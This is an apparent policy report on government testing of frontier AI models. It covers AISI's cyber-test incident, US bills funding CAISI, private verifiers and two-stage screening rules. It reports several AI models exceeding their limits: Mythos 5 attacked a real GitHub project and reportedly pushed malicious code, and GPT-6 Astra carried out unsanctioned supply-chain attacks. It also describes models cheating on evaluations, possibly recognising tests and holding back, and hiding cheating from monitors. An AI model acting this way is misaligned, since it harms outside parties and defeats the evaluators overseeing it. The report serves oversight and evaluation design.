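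In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were in a test. A government deciding whether to release a model would need to know which explanation is right.

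Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model writes that its targets are simulated. They found that what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings was a poor guide to why it acted as it did. This also makes it harder to find models that recognise a test and hold back, because evaluators who search the reasoning for remarks about being tested may be misled.

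### What safer tests cost

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it could resume most of its testing that week. Several of its teams had worked on three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- **Internet access.** AISI tightened its network controls. Before a test gets internet access, somebody now has to justify it.
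- **Monitoring.** New software watches evaluations as they run. AISI had promised in August that it would be able to flag or block actions outside a test's scope.
- **Test design.** AISI reassessed its evaluations and the environments in which they run. It had promised to plan for agents that exceed their instructions, and to check that the intended route through each task works.

AISI called this a first phase, and its reference to "most" testing meant that some was still on hold. In August it had also begun checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. It planned an independent review by METR, but the two hadn't agreed on the review's scope.

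The pause lasted about two months, twice the longest access period in the US executive order. Most of that was a one-off delay. But each new test will now need extra checks before it starts, and developers can release a new model in the meantime.

Tighter controls can also make a test less realistic. A real attacker can download tools, look up documentation and try many routes into a network. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* points out that if testers block the difficult routes in advance, they may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. The article suggests starting with simulated networks and copies of online services, then moving to authorised targets with decoy data, and using outside systems only in exceptional cases.

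Someone has to build and update those copies, and the model may notice that they are fake. But they can still reveal a lot. In September, using only simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI probably also ran Zero Energy under its new controls for at least the newest model. If so, the controls still allowed a perfect score.

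A less realistic test is at least safe for people outside the test. Evaluators can't rely on the model to respect its limits, and AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Reading the transcripts

AISI can still catch most cheating by combining automated monitors with human readers, but the readers' time is expensive. The cyber test priced earlier has 480 scored runs on narrow tasks and 200 on ranges. If an expert needs half an hour for each narrow run and two hours for each range run, reading them all takes 640 hours. At IFP's staff costs, that costs about $125,000, slightly more than the middle estimate for the computing needed to score the model once. CAISI might have 16 testers, and the reading would occupy all of them for a week.

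A monitor can reduce the number of transcripts experts have to read. Suppose models cheat in 11% of the 680 runs, and the monitor flags 90% of those runs and 5% of the honest ones. Experts would then spend roughly 90 hours reading about 98 transcripts, instead of reading all 680. The monitor would miss seven or eight runs with cheating, which could raise the score by about 1 percentage point. The greater danger is that the missed runs won't be typical, because the best-hidden cheating is the most likely to get past the monitor and may be concentrated on the hard tasks that decide whether a model crosses the threshold.

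Testers looking only for inflated scores can concentrate on successful runs. Those who also want to find models that hold back have to read the failed runs too, and may have to judge whether a model was stuck or had stopped trying. AISI has released two free tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help with this work. Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's actions, choose what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript.

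Evaluators have to automate the review of older transcripts because there are too many to read. AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time it published its technical report on the July incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One person spending half an hour on each would need about 11 years to read them all. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious.

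Checking the results can therefore take longer than running the test. AISI warned that pressure to keep up with fast releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to verify their results. An agency with a 30-day limit might have to choose between doing more runs and properly checking the ones it has.

Months after announcing a score, an agency may discover that the test was set up incorrectly. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises the question of whether an evaluator in that position could tell a customer which runs the fault affected. A government would need to know this for every model it had restricted or cleared on the basis of those runs, so it needs to keep each run's configuration along with the transcript.

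## What would make official tests good enough?

Official tests could support obligations much better if CAISI had about as much money as AISI, if the law gave evaluators access to unreleased models, and if the result of a cheap test led to a closer review instead of an automatic restriction. No bill in Congress appears to do all three. One bill that would establish CAISI in law might even make it harder to base obligations on the center's results.

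### More money for CAISI

That bill is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The White House has requested more than $20 million for 2027.

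Other estimates of what CAISI needs are higher. IFP estimated that a "limited" version, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. It estimated $84 million a year for an "equipped" version, which could do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored H.R. 9363, said at a July hearing that the center would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop.

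The table applies IFP's assumptions about staff and computing to each sum. Its last column uses the middle ($545,000) and low ($109,000) estimates of the computing cost of a reliable cyber test.

| Yearly budget | Source | Staff | Cyber tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 44 | 2 to 12 |
| $26 million | IFP, limited | 57 | 3 to 16 |
| $84 million | IFP, equipped | 185 | 10 to 52 |
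| $100 million | Obernolte | 220 | 12 to 62 |

CAISI could do somewhat more of its current work with $20 million, but it would struggle to find a second team to repeat each test. With $84 million, it could have separate teams for building, running and repeating tests. IFP allocates $24.6 million of that to developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to monitoring AI progress and running tests, excluding support staff, contracts and computing.

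The most ambitious plan is "CAISI+", in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, and would employ 80 to 150 technical staff. It would have its own computing facility, secure enough to protect developers' model weights from a hostile state. According to the memo, 128 to 512 advanced chips could be enough.

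If CAISI had a copy of a closed model in such a facility, it could test the model about as freely as an open-weight one. But developers would have to hand over the weights, and under the memo, the White House would only study whether the law should require access. The facility would also take time to build, since construction is scheduled to start a year or more into the project.

More money would help with precision, elicitation, headroom and repeatability. It wouldn't give CAISI a right to test anything, or protect an unwelcome result from political pressure. AISI already has about the budget that IFP describes for an "equipped" CAISI, yet it still missed Mythos 5.1, and its hardest cyber range was beaten at the first attempt.

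Higher pay would help too. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text offered on June 22, would let CAISI hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. Fifteen people would equal about a third of the 44 staff in the table. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes that the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000, so a wide pay gap would remain. The institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants CAISI to have $50 million to $100 million a year.

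The same text could stop a CAISI test score from triggering an obligation, because it would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a developer shares with CAISI to regulate the developer's related activities. A score might not count as shared information, because CAISI produces it, but CAISI could do so only with access from the developer. A developer facing a restriction would surely argue that the ban applies. The clause makes sense in a voluntary programme, where companies share more if nobody can use the information against them. If Congress wants a CAISI score to trigger an obligation, it should exempt test results from the ban.

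The bill doesn't appear to have had a vote in the full House, and it will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, backs more funding, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported $100 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte proposed that amount and withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, but Transformer's sources said he withdrew it because a House rule capped the bill at $20 million.

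### Moving CAISI

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed moving CAISI out of NIST in a discussion draft dated June 2, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would keep the center in the Commerce Department. H.R. 9363 would leave it in NIST and allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study a move.

Others have considered the departments of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. They worry that Commerce's mission to promote growth could conflict with a finding that delays a product. The Energy Department could probably offer the most to a testing body, because it has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Its weapons specialists could help make tests more valid, because they know which steps in making a weapon are hard.

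CAISI could get much of this help without moving. IFP expects it to build chemical, biological and nuclear tests in partnership with Energy or Homeland Security anyway. If the center moved and took a year to settle into a new department, models' cyber time horizons could grow about sixfold in that year at the recent pace. A security department would also probably classify more of the work, so fewer people could repeat a test or take a job building one.

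Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would leave CAISI where it is and give the NSA the main responsibility for reviewing models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological abilities. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing a model.

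This is the most direct answer to the access problem, because a developer could no longer decline a test. But the government would have to test quickly, since a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. AISI's pause after its July incident lasted about two months, which would have used up even the extended period. The bill also gives the NSA no more time or money to build better tests. It would guarantee a test, but the result could still be imprecise or too low.

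### Private verifiers, embedded evaluators and auditors

Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license private bodies to do most of the checking. Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to hire an "independent verification organization" within a year, then twice a year after that. The rules for these verifiers cover several of the seven requirements:

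- **Access.** Developers must give verifiers unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If a developer limits this, the verifier has to report it.
- **Headroom.** An applicant for a licence must explain how it will keep its benchmarks and methods current. CAISI must revoke the licence if new technology makes them obsolete.
- **Repeatability.** Developers and verifiers keep their records for at least five years, and CAISI can order another audit to reproduce a finding.

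Fathom, a group that supports the approach, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law. That is an advantage because a cyber range can become too easy within months. The draft would also fund CAISI generously, with $100 million a year for three years plus fees from verifiers and large developers. CAISI could spend the fees without a new vote in Congress.

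But the verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, not produce a score that could trigger an obligation. Under the draft, safeguards are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as help with weapons or a cyberattack without human oversight. Two honest verifiers could disagree about whether safeguards meet this standard even with the same test results. Transformer also notes that developers wouldn't have to follow the verifiers' recommendations.

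The developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it, so a lenient firm could win more business. The draft requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, but it would be safer for CAISI to assign them. The draft also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless they committed wilful misconduct. A careless verifier would therefore mainly risk losing its licence, and only if CAISI noticed the carelessness. The scheme would expire after three years, so if the first audits came at the end of year one, there would be only four or five rounds.

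Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on July 23. According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, the bill keeps licensed verifiers for "very large" developers and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A test result could help justify a suspension, but the service's summary includes no fixed threshold.

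The bill is now in doubt. Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would let states keep stricter rules, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Representative Ted Lieu, who is joining their leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, expects interest from both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Trump will still be president.

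In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies, though no law required it. These evaluators could see training records, reasoning traces and early versions of a model. METR has said that outsiders need this kind of access to rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection. Embedded evaluators could also start before a model is finished, which would ease the shortage of time. But because the arrangement is voluntary, a company can limit what they see or ask them to leave. To rely on their findings, a government would at least need to approve the evaluators, receive their reports directly and know when the company had refused their requests.

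The auditors in the White House accord have the narrower job of checking internal controls, which are a company's procedures for managing risk. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised and told its board the results, but the tests may still be too easy. The timetable is also awkward, because companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they settle minimum standards for the controls.

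### Sharing tests among institutes

National institutes could replace tests faster if they built them together. Three institutes could each build one cyber range at a time, with staggered start dates, and have a new range ready about every seven weeks. One institute working alone would need to keep two or three under construction at all times. A partner could also do the independent repeat, as AISI and CAISI could have done for each other when they tested Kimi K3 together.

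Sharing would also spread mistakes. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy made the test easier than AISI intended, and if other countries had used the same range, their scores would have had the same flaw. Each additional institute would also give more people access to secret questions. The partners could reduce both risks by sharing most tasks and each keeping a private set. If a model did far better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, they would suspect a leak.

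Politics is the bigger obstacle, as the White House showed in September when it asked developers to keep models from AISI. H.R. 9363 would help by letting CAISI share information and exchange staff with foreign institutes, except in adversary countries. But the bill bans American governments from using developers' information for regulation and doesn't mention foreign ones, so a British rule could apparently rely on shared evidence that an American rule couldn't.

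### Making the test's job easier

A government can also make less depend on the test by naming a dangerous ability in the law and letting the evaluator choose and replace the tasks. H.R. 9363 comes close to this. It would give CAISI 180 days to publish a definition of covered systems, including the capabilities that matter for security, and CAISI could update it later. The definition would give developers the public description that the executive order's framework lacks, though the bill attaches no restriction to it.

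Officials can use a compute threshold, like the one in the EU's AI Act, to decide which models need testing, without arguing about prompts or cheating. The draft Great American AI Act counts both original training and later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by splitting up the work. But compute doesn't measure danger directly, and a more efficient developer may reach the same ability with less of it, so officials would also need the power to test smaller models that worried them.

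A two-stage rule screens models with a cheap test. Models that pass can go on sale, and the others get a longer and better test before officials make any decision about them.

Suppose 100 models exceed the compute threshold over three years, and 10 of them are dangerous. The screen takes three days and costs $20,000 per model, about what AISI would pay to score a model once. It flags 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. The second test takes a month and costs $550,000 per model. It flags 95% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. The error rates are invented, and the example assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently.

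The screen flags 9.5 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones on average, so 27.5 go on to the second test. The second test confirms about 9 of the dangerous models and wrongly restricts about 1 harmless one. The next table compares this two-test rule with simpler rules. Its last row uses a more sensitive screen, which flags 99% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Cost of testing | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Harmless models restricted, out of 90 |
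|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | $2 million | 0.5 | 18 |
| Second test for every model | $55 million | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Screen, then second test | $17 million | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| More sensitive screen, then second test | $27 million | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The two-stage rule costs less than a third as much as testing every model fully, and it restricts far fewer harmless models. But it misses twice as many dangerous ones, because a dangerous model goes unrestricted if either test fails to flag it. Making the screen more sensitive prevents most of those extra misses for another $10 million. The screen can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads only to another month of testing.

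If a missed danger costs $900 million and a false alarm $100 million, as in the first section's invented example, errors would cost about $970 million under the basic two-stage rule and about $900 million if every model took the full test. The difference is more than the two-stage rule saves on tests, so a government that considered only these costs would test every model fully. But that would also put another 72 models through a month of testing. If a three-month delay costs $100 million, a one-month delay costs about $33 million per model, or $2.4 billion for all 72. Developers could avoid some of this delay by submitting models early.

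Spread over three years, the $17 million is $5.7 million a year, about what IFP's equipped CAISI would have for computing. The $20 million CAISI in H.R. 9363 would have about $1.4 million for computing.

The screen has fewer requirements. It can be less precise, and if officials replace its tasks and set the new line slightly too low, the only harm is that too many models go on to the second test. But it needs good elicitation, because a model that holds back or gets poor prompts may never reach the second test. Officials could guard against this by fully testing a random tenth of the models the screen clears, which would cost another $4 million. If the screen missed only one model, this check probably wouldn't catch it, but it could reveal that the screen had stopped working.

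The second test still has to meet every requirement if its score decides the outcome. Officials could instead treat the score as one piece of evidence, along with uplift trials, the developer's own results and expert advice. They would then have to give reasons that a court could review, and the developer would be less certain what score is safe. That seems a fair trade-off for abilities this hard to measure.

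### Should governments build tests or check the developers'?

Developers already test their own models, and there is a good argument for letting them do most of the testing. They have the models, including versions without safeguards, months before anyone else, and they don't need permission to run them. They can pay for the best people and as much computing as a test requires. They are also the first to notice when a test becomes too easy. Drug companies run their own clinical trials and regulators check the results. AI agencies could likewise check developers' results instead of rebuilding expensive tests every few months. A small agency might prevent more harm by reviewing five developers' tests well than by building a single mediocre test of its own.

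IFP accepts part of this argument even though it wants a much larger CAISI. It budgets few CAISI staff for testing general capabilities because industry is already good at that. It still wants CAISI to run and review such tests as an independent check.

A developer facing a restriction can easily get a low score without lying. It can stop looking for better prompts, use a small token budget or count every doubtful run as a failure. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending only on how METR counted cheating. An inspector with the full record could recalculate that score, but couldn't correct for poor elicitation. The transcripts show only the prompts the developer tried, so the inspector has to run the model to find better ones.

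Unlike CAISI, drug regulators can demand data and refuse approval, and they employ people who know how to design a trial. An agency that has never built a cyber range would struggle to tell whether someone else's range is realistic or whether its builders left an easy way in. Even Anthropic and Irregular, which both have plenty of such experience, failed for months to notice that their tests were connected to the internet. Some knowledge also exists only inside government. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the security clearances to replace official reviews. Most developers' staff also lack the clearances needed for tests that depend on classified weapons research.

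These replies don't require a government to build every test. Developers could run the large, routine test sets under rules fixed in advance and give the agency full records. The agency could then concentrate on tests that need classified knowledge, and on a small secret set to check the developers' scores.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 30% of 100 tasks, but the agency finds that the model solves 45% of its own 100 tasks, which are about as hard. The gap is a little over two standard errors. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the agency would have good grounds to investigate. With five attempts at each task, the check would cost about $5,000 at the prices AISI has paid. The agency would still need its own experts to write the tasks, match them in difficulty to the developer's tasks, and replace them as models improve.
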